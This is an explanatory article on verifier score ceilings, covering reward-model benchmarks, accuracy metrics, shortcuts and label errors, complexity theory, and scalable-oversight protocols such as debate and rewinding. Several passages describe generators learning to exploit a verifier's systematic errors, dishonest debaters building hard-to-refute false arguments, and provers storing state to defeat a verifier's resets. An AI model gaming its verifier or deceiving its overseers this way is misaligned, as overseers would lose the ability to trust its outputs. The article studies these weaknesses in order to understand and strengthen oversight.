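# Verifier score ceilings: benchmark shortcuts or the true difficulty of checking answers

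## What a verifier's score measures, and what a ceiling could mean

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a candidate answer, usually from another model called the generator, is correct. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts, to grade models on benchmarks, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the generator towards whatever answers the verifier accepts. Verifiers also matter for scalable oversight, the methods that let people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. This supervision takes little compute if a small verifier can judge a large generator's work.

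Researchers usually compare verifiers on a fixed collection of answers already labeled right or wrong. On some collections, small verifiers score as high as models a hundred times their size. The score ceiling is the level at which scores stop rising as the verifier gets larger or uses more compute. A ceiling may mean that checking answers takes little capability, or that a verifier can pick out the right answers in that collection without checking them.

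### A small model level with a large one

A reward model is a verifier that learns from examples of better and worse answers to give each answer a numerical score. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) presents reward models with 400 million parameters, one of which scored 91.2% on the reasoning category of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Llama3-SteerLM-RM, which is 175 times larger at 70 billion parameters, scores 90.6% on the same category.

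*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardBench. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing therefore scores 50% on average. The reasoning category has 1,431 items. Of these, 447 pair a reference solution to a maths problem with a faulty one by a language model, and the other 984 pair a working program with a buggy one, in six programming languages. Maths and code count equally in the final score. With these sample sizes, a score near 91% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so Pan's model only ties with the larger one.

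The result is narrower still because Pan trained a separate specialist for each domain. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all the data at once scored 76.7% on reasoning, below even a 150-million-parameter reasoning specialist (83.3%). The 400-million-parameter specialists trailed the 70-billion-parameter model on chat (78.8% against 89.7%) and safety (89.3% against 92.8%). Pan also searched over learning rates, prompts and other settings, but does not say which data was used to choose among them. If it was RewardBench, the scores are slightly inflated.

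The formats also differ. Under the official rules, a reward model rates each answer alone, while Pan's models read both answers in one prompt and fill in a blank that names the better one. Pan acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. The format probably matters most for code, because a working program and a buggy version may differ by only a line or two. A model that sees both can go straight to those lines instead of searching a whole program for the bug.

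Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. Pan used the cleaned version of the Skywork preference data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that this version leaves out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. However, a model could still learn habits of style that the remaining data shares with the benchmark.

Near-ties also occur under other rules. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a 4-billion-parameter reward model that rates each answer separately scores 93.4% on RewardBench overall, against 93.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Developers use such scores to choose models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes replacing a 235-billion-parameter judge, used to compare answers during training, with a newer 27-billion-parameter model for performance and cost. The smaller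 model matched or beat the larger judge's average on three benchmarks (84.0% against 77.5% on JudgeBench) and fits on one server node instead of four.

### Matching an answer and checking one

The word "verifier" is used for quite different tools. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts them by what they compare an answer with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference by fixed rules. An execution-based checker runs the answer, for instance a program against unit tests. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. A general-purpose model that does this by following a grading prompt is called an LLM judge.

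Reward models learn from pairs. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of people preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ comes out as

exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training doesn't tie any particular score to "correct", which matters when someone wants a yes or no on a single answer.

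Verification tasks differ most in whether the verifier has a reference answer (reference-based) or not (reference-free). A reference-based verifier mostly has to judge whether two expressions mean the same thing, while a reference-free one must test the solution itself. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges both ways on the same 2,000 responses, half of them correct. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 92.0% with the reference and 74.4% without it. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 93.8% and 80.2%, so its lead over the smaller model grew from 1.8 points to 5.8 when the reference was removed.

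So a near-tie between models at matching answers to a reference is weak evidence about how well they check answers without one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports another such near-tie. When given the reference answer, Qwen3-4B agreed with the correct verdict in 92.26% of cases and a 120-billion-parameter model agreed in 95.24%. Scalable oversight mostly concerns work for which nobody has a reference answer.

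Verifiers also differ in how much of the work they examine. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) separates outcome verification, which judges a completed attempt, from process verification, which happens along the way, for example by running tests or inspecting intermediate results. In mathematics, process verification often means finding the faulty step in a solution. A verifier can reject a wrong solution without locating the error, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats these as different abilities that need separate scores. RewardBench's reasoning category tests only the choice between two finished answers.

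### The metrics

Accuracy is the share of a verifier's verdicts that match the labels, but benchmarks count verdicts in two ways. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), RewardBench uses pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, while VerifyBench uses an absolute verdict on each answer.

Pairwise accuracy, accuracy at a fixed threshold and AUROC can differ widely on the same scores. Suppose a verifier scores two answers to an easy problem, the right one at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.8, and two answers to a hard problem, the right one at 0.3 and the wrong one at 0.2. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, because the right answer scores higher on each problem. If it accepts every answer that scores above 0.5, it accepts both answers to the easy problem and rejects both answers to the hard one,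 so its accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong answer, across all problems and with no threshold. Here the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

For absolute verdicts, it matters whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of 500 maths problems. Its true-positive rate is therefore 83.8% and its true-negative rate 66.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates,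 in this case 75.1%. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 94.8%.

Balanced accuracy is useful when one label is much more common than the other. Yan and colleagues built a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, from answers on which five strong models had disagreed. It has 291 correct answers and 709 wrong ones. A verifier that rejects every answer scores 70.9% accuracy on it, slightly more than the 70.6% scored by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

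Overall accuracy can also hide a trade-off between accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. *VerifyBench* by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), an unrelated benchmark of the same name, reports that a specialist verifier with 9 billion parameters had higher overall accuracy than one with half a billion (91.0% against 88.8%) but accepted fewer of the correct answers (84.8% against 88.7%). Which verifier is better depends on whether rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one does more harm.

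Gupta and Joshi use a related quantity, the Youden index J, which is the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus one. For the LLM verifier above, J is 0.50. If the verifier gives a reward of 1 for every answer it accepts, a correct answer receives on average 0.50 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a perfect verifier. J also has a limitation, because it treats random and systematic errors alike, even though a generator can learn to trigger a systematic error, such as one that depends on a keyword in the response, but not a random one.

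Where the verifier's job is to choose among candidates, the natural measure is gap recovered: how far its choices move from random choice (0%) towards perfect choice (100%). Suvarna and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt each of 100 computer-terminal tasks 32 times. A random attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time. A perfect chooser would have reached 85.0%, since on the remaining tasks all 32 attempts failed and there was nothing to find. The same small model, acting as verifier, chose attempts that succeeded 54.2% of the time, so it recovered

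(54.2 − 42.0) / (85.0 − 42.0) = 28%

of the gap. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, reached 64.6%, or 53% of the gap. The measure strips out the success that comes free with a random pick. For a sense of scale, in a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) a verifier whose scores correlated at 0.5 with the truth achieved 50.2% of a perfect verifier's gain when it chose among 4,096 candidates.

Nearly all published figures of these kinds are static scores, which describe a fixed set of answers that nobody has optimised against the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* lists three properties that a verifier should have: its approvals track the truth, it takes far less compute to run than generating an answer, and a generator trained against it cannot systematically get false claims approved. A static score is evidence only about the first. Gupta and Joshi make a similar criticism of the literature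 they survey, because the published error rates come from fixed answers, while a generator's answers keep changing during training.

### What could hold a score at its ceiling

A tie between a small model and a large one doesn't establish a ceiling. When Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already scored 97.3% on the reasoning category, well above the 91% that Pan's model and its 70-billion-parameter rival both reached. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for answer matching. Its 3-billion-parameter specialist beat the general-purpose GPT-4.1 by 85.0% to 81.1%, but a 32-billion-parameter version of the same specialist reached 90.8%. Evidence of a ceiling would have to come from comparable verifiers of several sizes, with scores that stop rising as size increases. Even then, the plateau would have at least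 five possible causes.

**Checking the task is easy.** Many answers take far more work to find than to check, and for some tasks a small model may already have all the capability that checking needs. Pan leans toward this explanation, suggesting that light fine-tuning draws out reasoning ability that small models already have. Pan also acknowledges having no thorough account of why the method works.

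**The benchmark contains shortcuts.** A shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct verdict in one benchmark but isn't what makes an answer correct. In the maths half of RewardBench's reasoning category, the right and wrong solutions come from different sources, so they can differ in format as well as correctness. In Pan's own results, an older reward model, also with about 400 million parameters, scores 38.5% on reasoning, where random guessing would score about 50%. This suggests a shortcut, because a model can score that far below chance only if it gives higher scores to some feature that is more common in wrong answers. A model trained differently could favour the opposite feature and score well without being better at checking answers. Wrong answers that are too easy have much the same effect, because verifiers of every size catch them. A ceiling caused by shortcuts, overly easy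 wrong answers or faulty labels is a proxy ceiling.

**Labels are wrong, or information is missing.** If a share e of the labels is wrong, a perfect verifier scores 1 − e. A verifier with true accuracy a scores about a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, provided its errors are independent of the label errors. With a tenth of the labels wrong, a perfect verifier scores 90%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores about 86%. Lambert and colleagues point to older preference datasets where accuracy tops out between 60% and 70% because the human annotators disagreed with one another. Missing information also lowers scores. If a question does not say how much rounding is acceptable, no verifier can know whether 3.1 should pass for 3.14. Liu and colleagues left such items out of the *CompassVerifier* test set and gave faulty questions and broken responses a separate label, "invalid".

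Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, offer a way to look for bad labels item by item. They collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and modelled the chance that a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label as

c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, b is the item's difficulty, a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the floor from guessing. The term d is the item's ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the label. They flag an item when its answers fit better with d set to 0 than with d set to 1, which happens when agreement with the label falls as models get stronger.

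The audit flagged only 4 of about 1,100 reasoning items in RewardBench (under 1%), so bad labels cannot explain why two models' scores stop near 91% there. It flagged 13% and 10% of the items in the two chat categories, so the 70-billion-parameter model's 89.7% on chat may already be close to the highest score possible with those labels.

**The task has a difficulty limit.** Any verifier may need a minimum amount of compute, information or capability to reach a given accuracy, and every model on the curve may fall short of it. Scores then plateau because the task is hard, and they stay there until someone builds a verifier that meets the minimum. This is hard to distinguish from bad labels. As Land and Bikel acknowledge, when weak models guess and strong ones converge on the same tempting mistake, the pattern of answers is identical to that of a wrong label. Only someone who works through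 the item can tell which it is.

**The question format fails to elicit the ability.** In one test, Li and colleagues capped the verifiers' output at eight tokens. Under that cap, with full-length responses to judge, Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced no valid verdicts, while the half-billion-parameter specialist scored 88.8%. The cap left the Qwen3 models no room to reason before the verdict, so the result doesn't show whether they can check an answer. Scores also depend on the prompt. On VerifyBench-Hard, Liu and colleagues got 78.5% from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with the *CompassVerifier* prompt and about 63% with the benchmark's own. The format alone can therefore produce a tie or an upset when a specialist suited to it is compared with a generalist that isn't.

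### What each reading predicts

Four interventions can help separate these causes. The first, a partial-input test, hides part of what a real check would need, such as the problem that a solution is meant to solve. The second replaces the wrong answers with matched negatives, which differ from the right answer only in the point that makes them wrong. The third enlarges the verifier, and the fourth trains a generator to produce answers that the verifier scores highly.

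| Reading | Remove part of the input | Harden the wrong answers | Enlarge the verifier | Train a generator against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is cheap | Score falls towards chance | Small and large verifiers both hold up | Little gain, on this test or on others of the same task | Approval and true correctness rise together |
| Shortcuts | Score stays well above chance | Score falls sharply | Little gain here; gaps open on other tests | Approval rises while correctness stalls or falls |
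| Bad labels or missing information | Score falls | Plateau stays until someone fixes the labels or supplies the information | No gain; strong verifiers agree with one another against bad labels | Bad test labels: no effect. Missing information: errors gather where the verifier cannot see |
| Difficulty limit | Score falls | Score falls further | No gain until the verifier is capable enough, then a rise | Errors shift to those the verifier cannot catch |
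| Poor elicitation | Little change if the verdict hardly used the input | Little change until the format changes | Uneven gains; a better prompt or more room to reason helps more | Weak reward signal, which a better format strengthens |

No column alone can distinguish shortcuts from a difficulty limit. Both predict that accuracy will fall when the wrong answers get harder to detect, so telling them apart takes a much more capable verifier. If it recovers the lost accuracy, the checking was possible and the smaller models were not doing it. A high score on partial input counts against a benchmark only if visible errors can't explain it. For example, a verifier that rejects a solution containing the line 7 × 8 = 54 has done some real checking, even if it never saw the problem.

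Several of these causes can also affect the same benchmark. A set of 1,000 pairs might contain 600 that any competent reader could judge, 250 that can be answered from a formatting pattern, 50 with wrong labels and 100 that no current model can judge. A small verifier and a large one would both score about 90% if they got the first 850 right, missed the 50 with wrong labels and guessed correctly on about half of the last 100.

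## Theory: how much work checking must take, and what one score can reveal

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, gives the main reason to expect checking to take little work. It also identifies claims that nobody knows how to check efficiently. But a verifier can score well on a benchmark without doing the check that the theory describes, so these results alone cannot explain a particular score. Simple statistics show how much one score can reveal.

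### Finding an answer and checking one

Checking a completed Sudoku grid means confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Completing the grid can take a long search with many dead ends. The same gap appears with a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip through a network (a "graph") that follows the network's links and visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle through n points requires looking up only n links. But there are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips, or 181,440 for 10 points and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20, and nobody knows a fast method of finding a cycle that works on every graph.

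A method is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a method can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that such a method can check. For example, a cycle in a graph certifies that the graph has one. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow adds that the answer may matter little in practice, because existing programs may work well on the instances people care about even if P and NP differ. A hard problem can have many easy instances, and a benchmark may contain mostly those.

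The known gap between finding and checking can also shrink. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. 3-SAT is the problem of setting n true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of three-part conditions, and the hypothesis held that every method for solving it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new method beats that bound but is still far slower than polynomial time. The method also doesn't improve on what was known for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. When people call these problems hard, they mean that no one knows a polynomial-time method.

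Checking a tour's length takes much less work than proving that no shorter tour exists. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden* describes a tour of 24,978 Swedish cities that is 855,597 units long. Anyone can confirm the length by adding up 24,978 distances. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found the tour in March 2003, and by June researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter. Ruling out those last 69 units took until May 2004. The University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log* puts the solution time at 84.8 years on a single processor.

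In the traveling salesman problem, a tour proves that a tour of its length exists, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that proves no shorter tour exists and is short in every case. Many claims that people want a verifier to judge are also claims that something does not exist. For example, "This program has no security hole" is a claim about every possible attack, so a verifier that fails to find a hole has not proved the claim.

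### Choosing, verifying and generating

Many benchmarks ask a model to choose among answers, which also differs from verification. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) orders such tasks by difficulty using oracles, imaginary black boxes that each perform one task perfectly. A discrimination oracle receives a question and several options and picks the only correct one. A verification oracle receives a question and one answer and judges whether the answer is correct. A generation oracle receives only the question and produces a correct answer. If an oracle for one task can also do another, the first task is at least as hard as the second.

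Discrimination is the easiest of these tasks. A verification oracle can discriminate by judging each option and picking the one that passes, but not the reverse. A discrimination oracle needs a guarantee that one option is correct, and a verifier may be given only a wrong answer. RewardBench's pairs test discrimination, so the 91% that Pan's small model scored on reasoning is a result on the easiest task.

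When a question has a single correct answer, generation is at least as hard as verification, because a generation oracle can be used to check an answer by producing the correct one and comparing the two. Generating an answer with a verification oracle would require testing candidate strings until one passed, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

When a problem has many correct answers, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. If a share p of all possible strings is correct, random guessing succeeds after 1/p tries on average, which may be very few. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two graphs that are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Drawing one graph with three links and another with four is enough. Judging an arbitrary pair takes more work, because two graphs can match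 on every simple count and still not be isomorphic. But having many correct answers doesn't by itself make checking hard. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, and you can identify one by its last digit.

Chandak and colleagues also compared the tasks on real models, using MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, and the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Models were much better at picking the right option than at verification or generation, where even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached only about 60%. The verification scores understate how well these models judge a single answer, because a model passed on a question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected all the others. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass on only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of questions. The similar scores therefore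 don't show that verifying an answer is nearly as hard as generating one.

Chandak and colleagues also confirm Yan and colleagues' finding on VerifyBench that models grade answers more accurately when given a reference answer. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reference scored 0.97 for agreement with rule-based grades on MATH, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one.

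### A model that checks cycles it cannot find

If checking takes less ability than solving, a model should be able to learn to check problems that it cannot solve. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this is possible even for a type of reward model that seems to tie the two abilities together. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the original model writes answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability after training. The reward is

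r(x, y) = β · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where β is a positive constant. Giving correct answers a higher reward makes the model more likely to write them, so one might expect such a model to learn to solve whatever it learns to check.

The proof constructs a model that avoids this. It multiplies the original probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Every correct answer now scores exactly δ more than every wrong one, so the model ranks all pairs perfectly. Yet its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that factor is 100 and the original chance was one in a billion, the new chance is at most one in ten million. The construction shows that a perfect checker need not be able to solve the problem. But it takes the set of correct answers as given, so it doesn't show how large a network the checker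 needs or whether training would find it.

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-1B, an older language model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 graphs of 10 points, each paired with one ordering of the points that forms a Hamiltonian cycle and one that does not. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward model ranked the true cycle higher 99.3% of the time. An explicit reward model, which computes its score with an added output layer, did so 98.0% of the time. The researchers also had the implicit model try to write a cycle once for each of the 1,200 graphs, and it never succeeded. They repeated the training three times with the same result, so the success rate is probably below 0.1%.

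The amount of checking the task required depends on how the wrong orderings were chosen, but Razin and colleagues say only that these orderings do not form a cycle. Each graph starts with the 10 links of one cycle, and each of the other 35 possible links is added with probability 0.2, so a typical graph has 17 of the 45 possible links, or 38%. If the wrong orderings were drawn at random, a typical one would use missing links at about 6 of its 10 steps. A verifier that checked only four steps would catch such an ordering about 98% of the time. If it guessed in the remaining cases, it would rank 99% of pairs correctly, in line with the measured scores.

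Matched negatives would be a much harder test. If every wrong ordering broke the rules at only one step, looking up four steps would find the fault 40% of the time, and accuracy with guessing would fall to 70%. A partial-input test would miss this weakness. With the graph hidden, true cycles and random orderings look alike, so accuracy would drop to chance, and the benchmark could appear to require a full check.

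The experiment is also weak evidence about how hard it is to find cycles. An ordinary program can try all 181,440 round trips through 10 points almost instantly. Pythia-1B failed to write cycles because it had not learned how, and success at this size would not have shown that it could handle large graphs. The result does show that training can teach a model to rank answers it cannot produce.

### The dispute over "verifier's law"

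In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei uses the gap between solving and checking to forecast which tasks AI will master. According to his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task suits this training if people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdicts closely match solution quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

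Wei accepts that checking is not always easier than solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that takes a moment to propose may take years to test. An answer key or a good set of software tests makes each later check quick, but someone has to write the key or the tests first.

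The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that verification is not, in general, easier than generation. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually halts, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that this difficulty concerns borderline cases, which a customer can refuse. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who orders a program that halts can send one back if it is unclear whether it halts.

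Wentworth answers that a supplier may be trying to fool the customer, in which case the bad product will not look like a borderline case. Christiano expects other AI systems to help here, because a security hole in a large program is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Another participant in the discussion objected that repeatedly finding and fixing holes never shows that none remain. The travelling salesman problem has the same difficulty, since it is easy to confirm that one tour is shorter than another but hard to confirm that no shorter tour exists.

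In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to everyday goods, expecting that close research into almost any household object would reveal flaws the owner had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A commenter reports that research into popular products instead mostly turns up good design decisions. The commenter adds that enough effort could improve almost anything, so what matters is how much effort it takes to find a flaw worth fixing.

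Christiano has suggested looking for flaws that, even once pointed out, take an expert one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. Some evidence comes from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Christiano looked at several entries and found the tricks easy to recognise once explained. Wentworth considers the lack of counterexamples weak evidence, because people would fail to notice many of them. His objection is fair for household goods but weaker for software, where anyone who finds a hole can demonstrate the attack.

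Scores on existing benchmarks can't settle this dispute. Wei notes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition on the list except the one about ranking by degree. Their tasks are easy to check once someone has prepared an answer key or a set of tests. The dispute is mostly about work that has neither, so a small verifier's success on a benchmark is weak evidence about such work.

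### Protocols that lower the judge's cost

A verifier can sometimes do far less work than it would alone if it can question the system that produced the answer. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier to try to convince it of a claim. Under a good protocol, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one.

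In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two provers defend opposing claims. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If their values differ, the dispute lies in the first half, and otherwise it lies in the second. After about 20 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks only that step. In theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes all of NP and probably much more.

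The saving depends on strong assumptions. If both debaters agree on a false halfway value, the judge searches the wrong half. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, write that debate needs two AI models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of them truthful. For truthfulness to be the better strategy, refuting a lie must be easier than telling one. Later research found that this condition can fail, because a dishonest debater can construct a long argument whose flaw is too hard for the honest debater to locate.

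Interactive proofs with a single prover also cover all of PSPACE, but the standard ones require a computation in which every step can be inspected. Oversight often involves steps that can't be, such as asking a person for a judgement, running an experiment or searching the web. Theorists model such a step as a query to an oracle, a black box that answers without showing how. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, explain that the PSPACE result for debate still holds when the computation can query any such oracle, but the result for a single prover does not.

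As Chen and colleagues recount, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can succinctly verify every computation that consults an oracle, where "succinctly" means in much less time and with far fewer oracle queries than the computation itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a hard case in which the computation reads a row of random bits from the oracle and accepts only if every bit is 0. A single 1 makes it reject, so a verifier cannot safely skip any bit. The same problem arises with a contract that is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve all 1,000 of its clauses. If one clause is bad, a verifier that asks the lawyer about 50 clauses at random will miss it 95% of the time.

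Chiesa and colleagues name three ways around the limit:

- **An honest opponent.** In a debate, the truthful prover can direct the judge to the bad clause.
- **A robust computation.** Its result stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover who wants to defend a false result must then falsify more than that share, and spot checks will probably catch it. With ε at 5%, 60 random checks find a false answer at least 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority view.
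- **Signed answers.** The oracle attaches a cryptographic signature to each answer. The prover can then present the answers with proof of their origin, and the verifier doesn't have to ask again. Everyone must trust the signer.

Chen and colleagues also construct a protocol for oracles with a simple algebraic form, those that a low-degree polynomial can represent.

A verifier can check robust computations with far less work than running them would take. Guan and colleagues let the verifier restore an AI prover to an earlier saved state between questions, so that the prover cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. They tested this with a small classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, while evaluating the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million. The method saved running time only for computations with more than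 about seven million oracle queries, and the verifier first had to process a full description of the computation. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

These protocols establish the oracle's answer, so if the oracle is human judgement and people make the same mistake every time, a sound protocol will confirm the mistake. Most benchmarks test a verifier that reads a finished answer and cannot ask questions about it, so a difficulty limit found there need not apply to the same model inside a protocol.

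### What one score can reveal

Complexity results describe the work that a correct check takes. They leave open whether a verifier with a score of 90% did that work. Suppose that a share s of a benchmark's items contains a shortcut and that the verifier relies on it wherever it appears. The shortcut gives the right verdict with probability r. On the remaining items, a share 1 − s, the verifier has accuracy c. Adding the two groups together gives

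observed accuracy = s · r + (1 − s) · c.

With s = 0.8, r = 0.98 and c = 0.6, the score is 0.784 + 0.120 = 0.904. A verifier that checks every answer and is right 90.4% of the time, on a benchmark with no shortcuts, gets the same score. Many other combinations also produce it:

| Share of items with a shortcut (s) | Reliability of the shortcut (r) | Accuracy on the other items (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
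| 0 | – | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.858 | 0.904 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.600 | 0.904 |
| 0.85 | 0.975 | 0.500 | 0.904 |

In the last case, the verifier does no better than chance wherever the shortcut is missing. The score is one number that depends on three unknowns, so it cannot determine any of them. Adding items of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity.

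An estimate of s narrows the possible range of c, the accuracy on items without a shortcut. Because r cannot exceed 1, c must be at least (score − s)/(1 − s). For a score of 0.904, c is at least 0.81 if at most half the items contain a shortcut, but this lower bound falls to 0.52 if 80% do.

Shortcuts also make verifiers look more alike than they are. Suppose a larger verifier relies on the same shortcut but has an accuracy of 0.8 on the other items, compared with 0.6 for the small one. Its score is 0.944, so a 20-point difference in checking ability shows up as a 4-point difference in score. On a 200-item test, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. A near-tie between a small verifier and a large one is therefore weak evidence that they check equally well.

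Razin and colleagues found that the same underlying models can score very differently depending on their training data. They trained explicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 200 maths items from RewardBench. Average accuracy was 98.8% after training on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions, but 51.3%, close to chance, after training on 2,000 pairs of general chat answers. The maths training may have drawn out an ability to check solutions, or it may have taught the models a cue shared by the training and test pairs, and the 98.8% score is consistent with both explanations. Implicit reward models trained on the same maths pairs scored only 51.5%, which Razin and colleagues attribute to these models relying more on the particular words in an answer.

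Telling the explanations apart requires a second measurement under changed conditions. In the example with s = 0.8, a model given only the shortcut and guessing on the other items would score 0.784 + 0.100 = 0.884. On a benchmark without shortcuts, it would score 0.5. Chandak and colleagues ran this kind of test on multiple-choice exams by hiding the questions. Such a test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular verifier uses it when given the whole input.

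Wrong labels have a different effect, which is easier to correct for. Solving the earlier formula for a share e of wrong labels gives the verifier's true accuracy:

true accuracy = (score − e) / (1 − 2e).

When the label error rate e is 5%, a perfect verifier scores 95%. If a verifier's errors are unrelated to the label errors, a score of 90.4% corresponds to a true accuracy of 94.9%. A score above 1 − e shows that the errors are related. For example, a verifier that scores 97% when 5% of the labels are wrong must agree with wrong labels on at least 2% of the items. It may have learned the same mistake as the annotators, or a shortcut that predicts the label whether or not the label is right.

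### How much information a verifier can use

The mixture formula takes c, the accuracy without shortcuts, as given. Information theory can describe what limits c. Let X be everything the verifier sees and Y the correct verdict. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verdict before seeing anything, which is 1 bit when half the answers are correct. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has seen X. The difference between the two entropies, I(X; Y), is the information X contains about the verdict.

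This measure ignores effort. A graph fully determines whether it has a Hamiltonian cycle, so it contains all the information needed to judge the claim that it has one, even if working that out would take centuries. V-information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, restricts the observer to a class V of predictors. The class might consist of every verifier that fine-tuning could produce from a given small model. Each predictor f assigns a probability f[x](y) to verdict y after seeing x, and the predictors must also be able to ignore the input. The definitions are

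H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average without any input. If the best verifier in the class always gives 90% to one verdict and is right 90% of the time, H_V(Y | X) is 0.47 bits. With half the answers correct, the usable information is then 0.53 bits.

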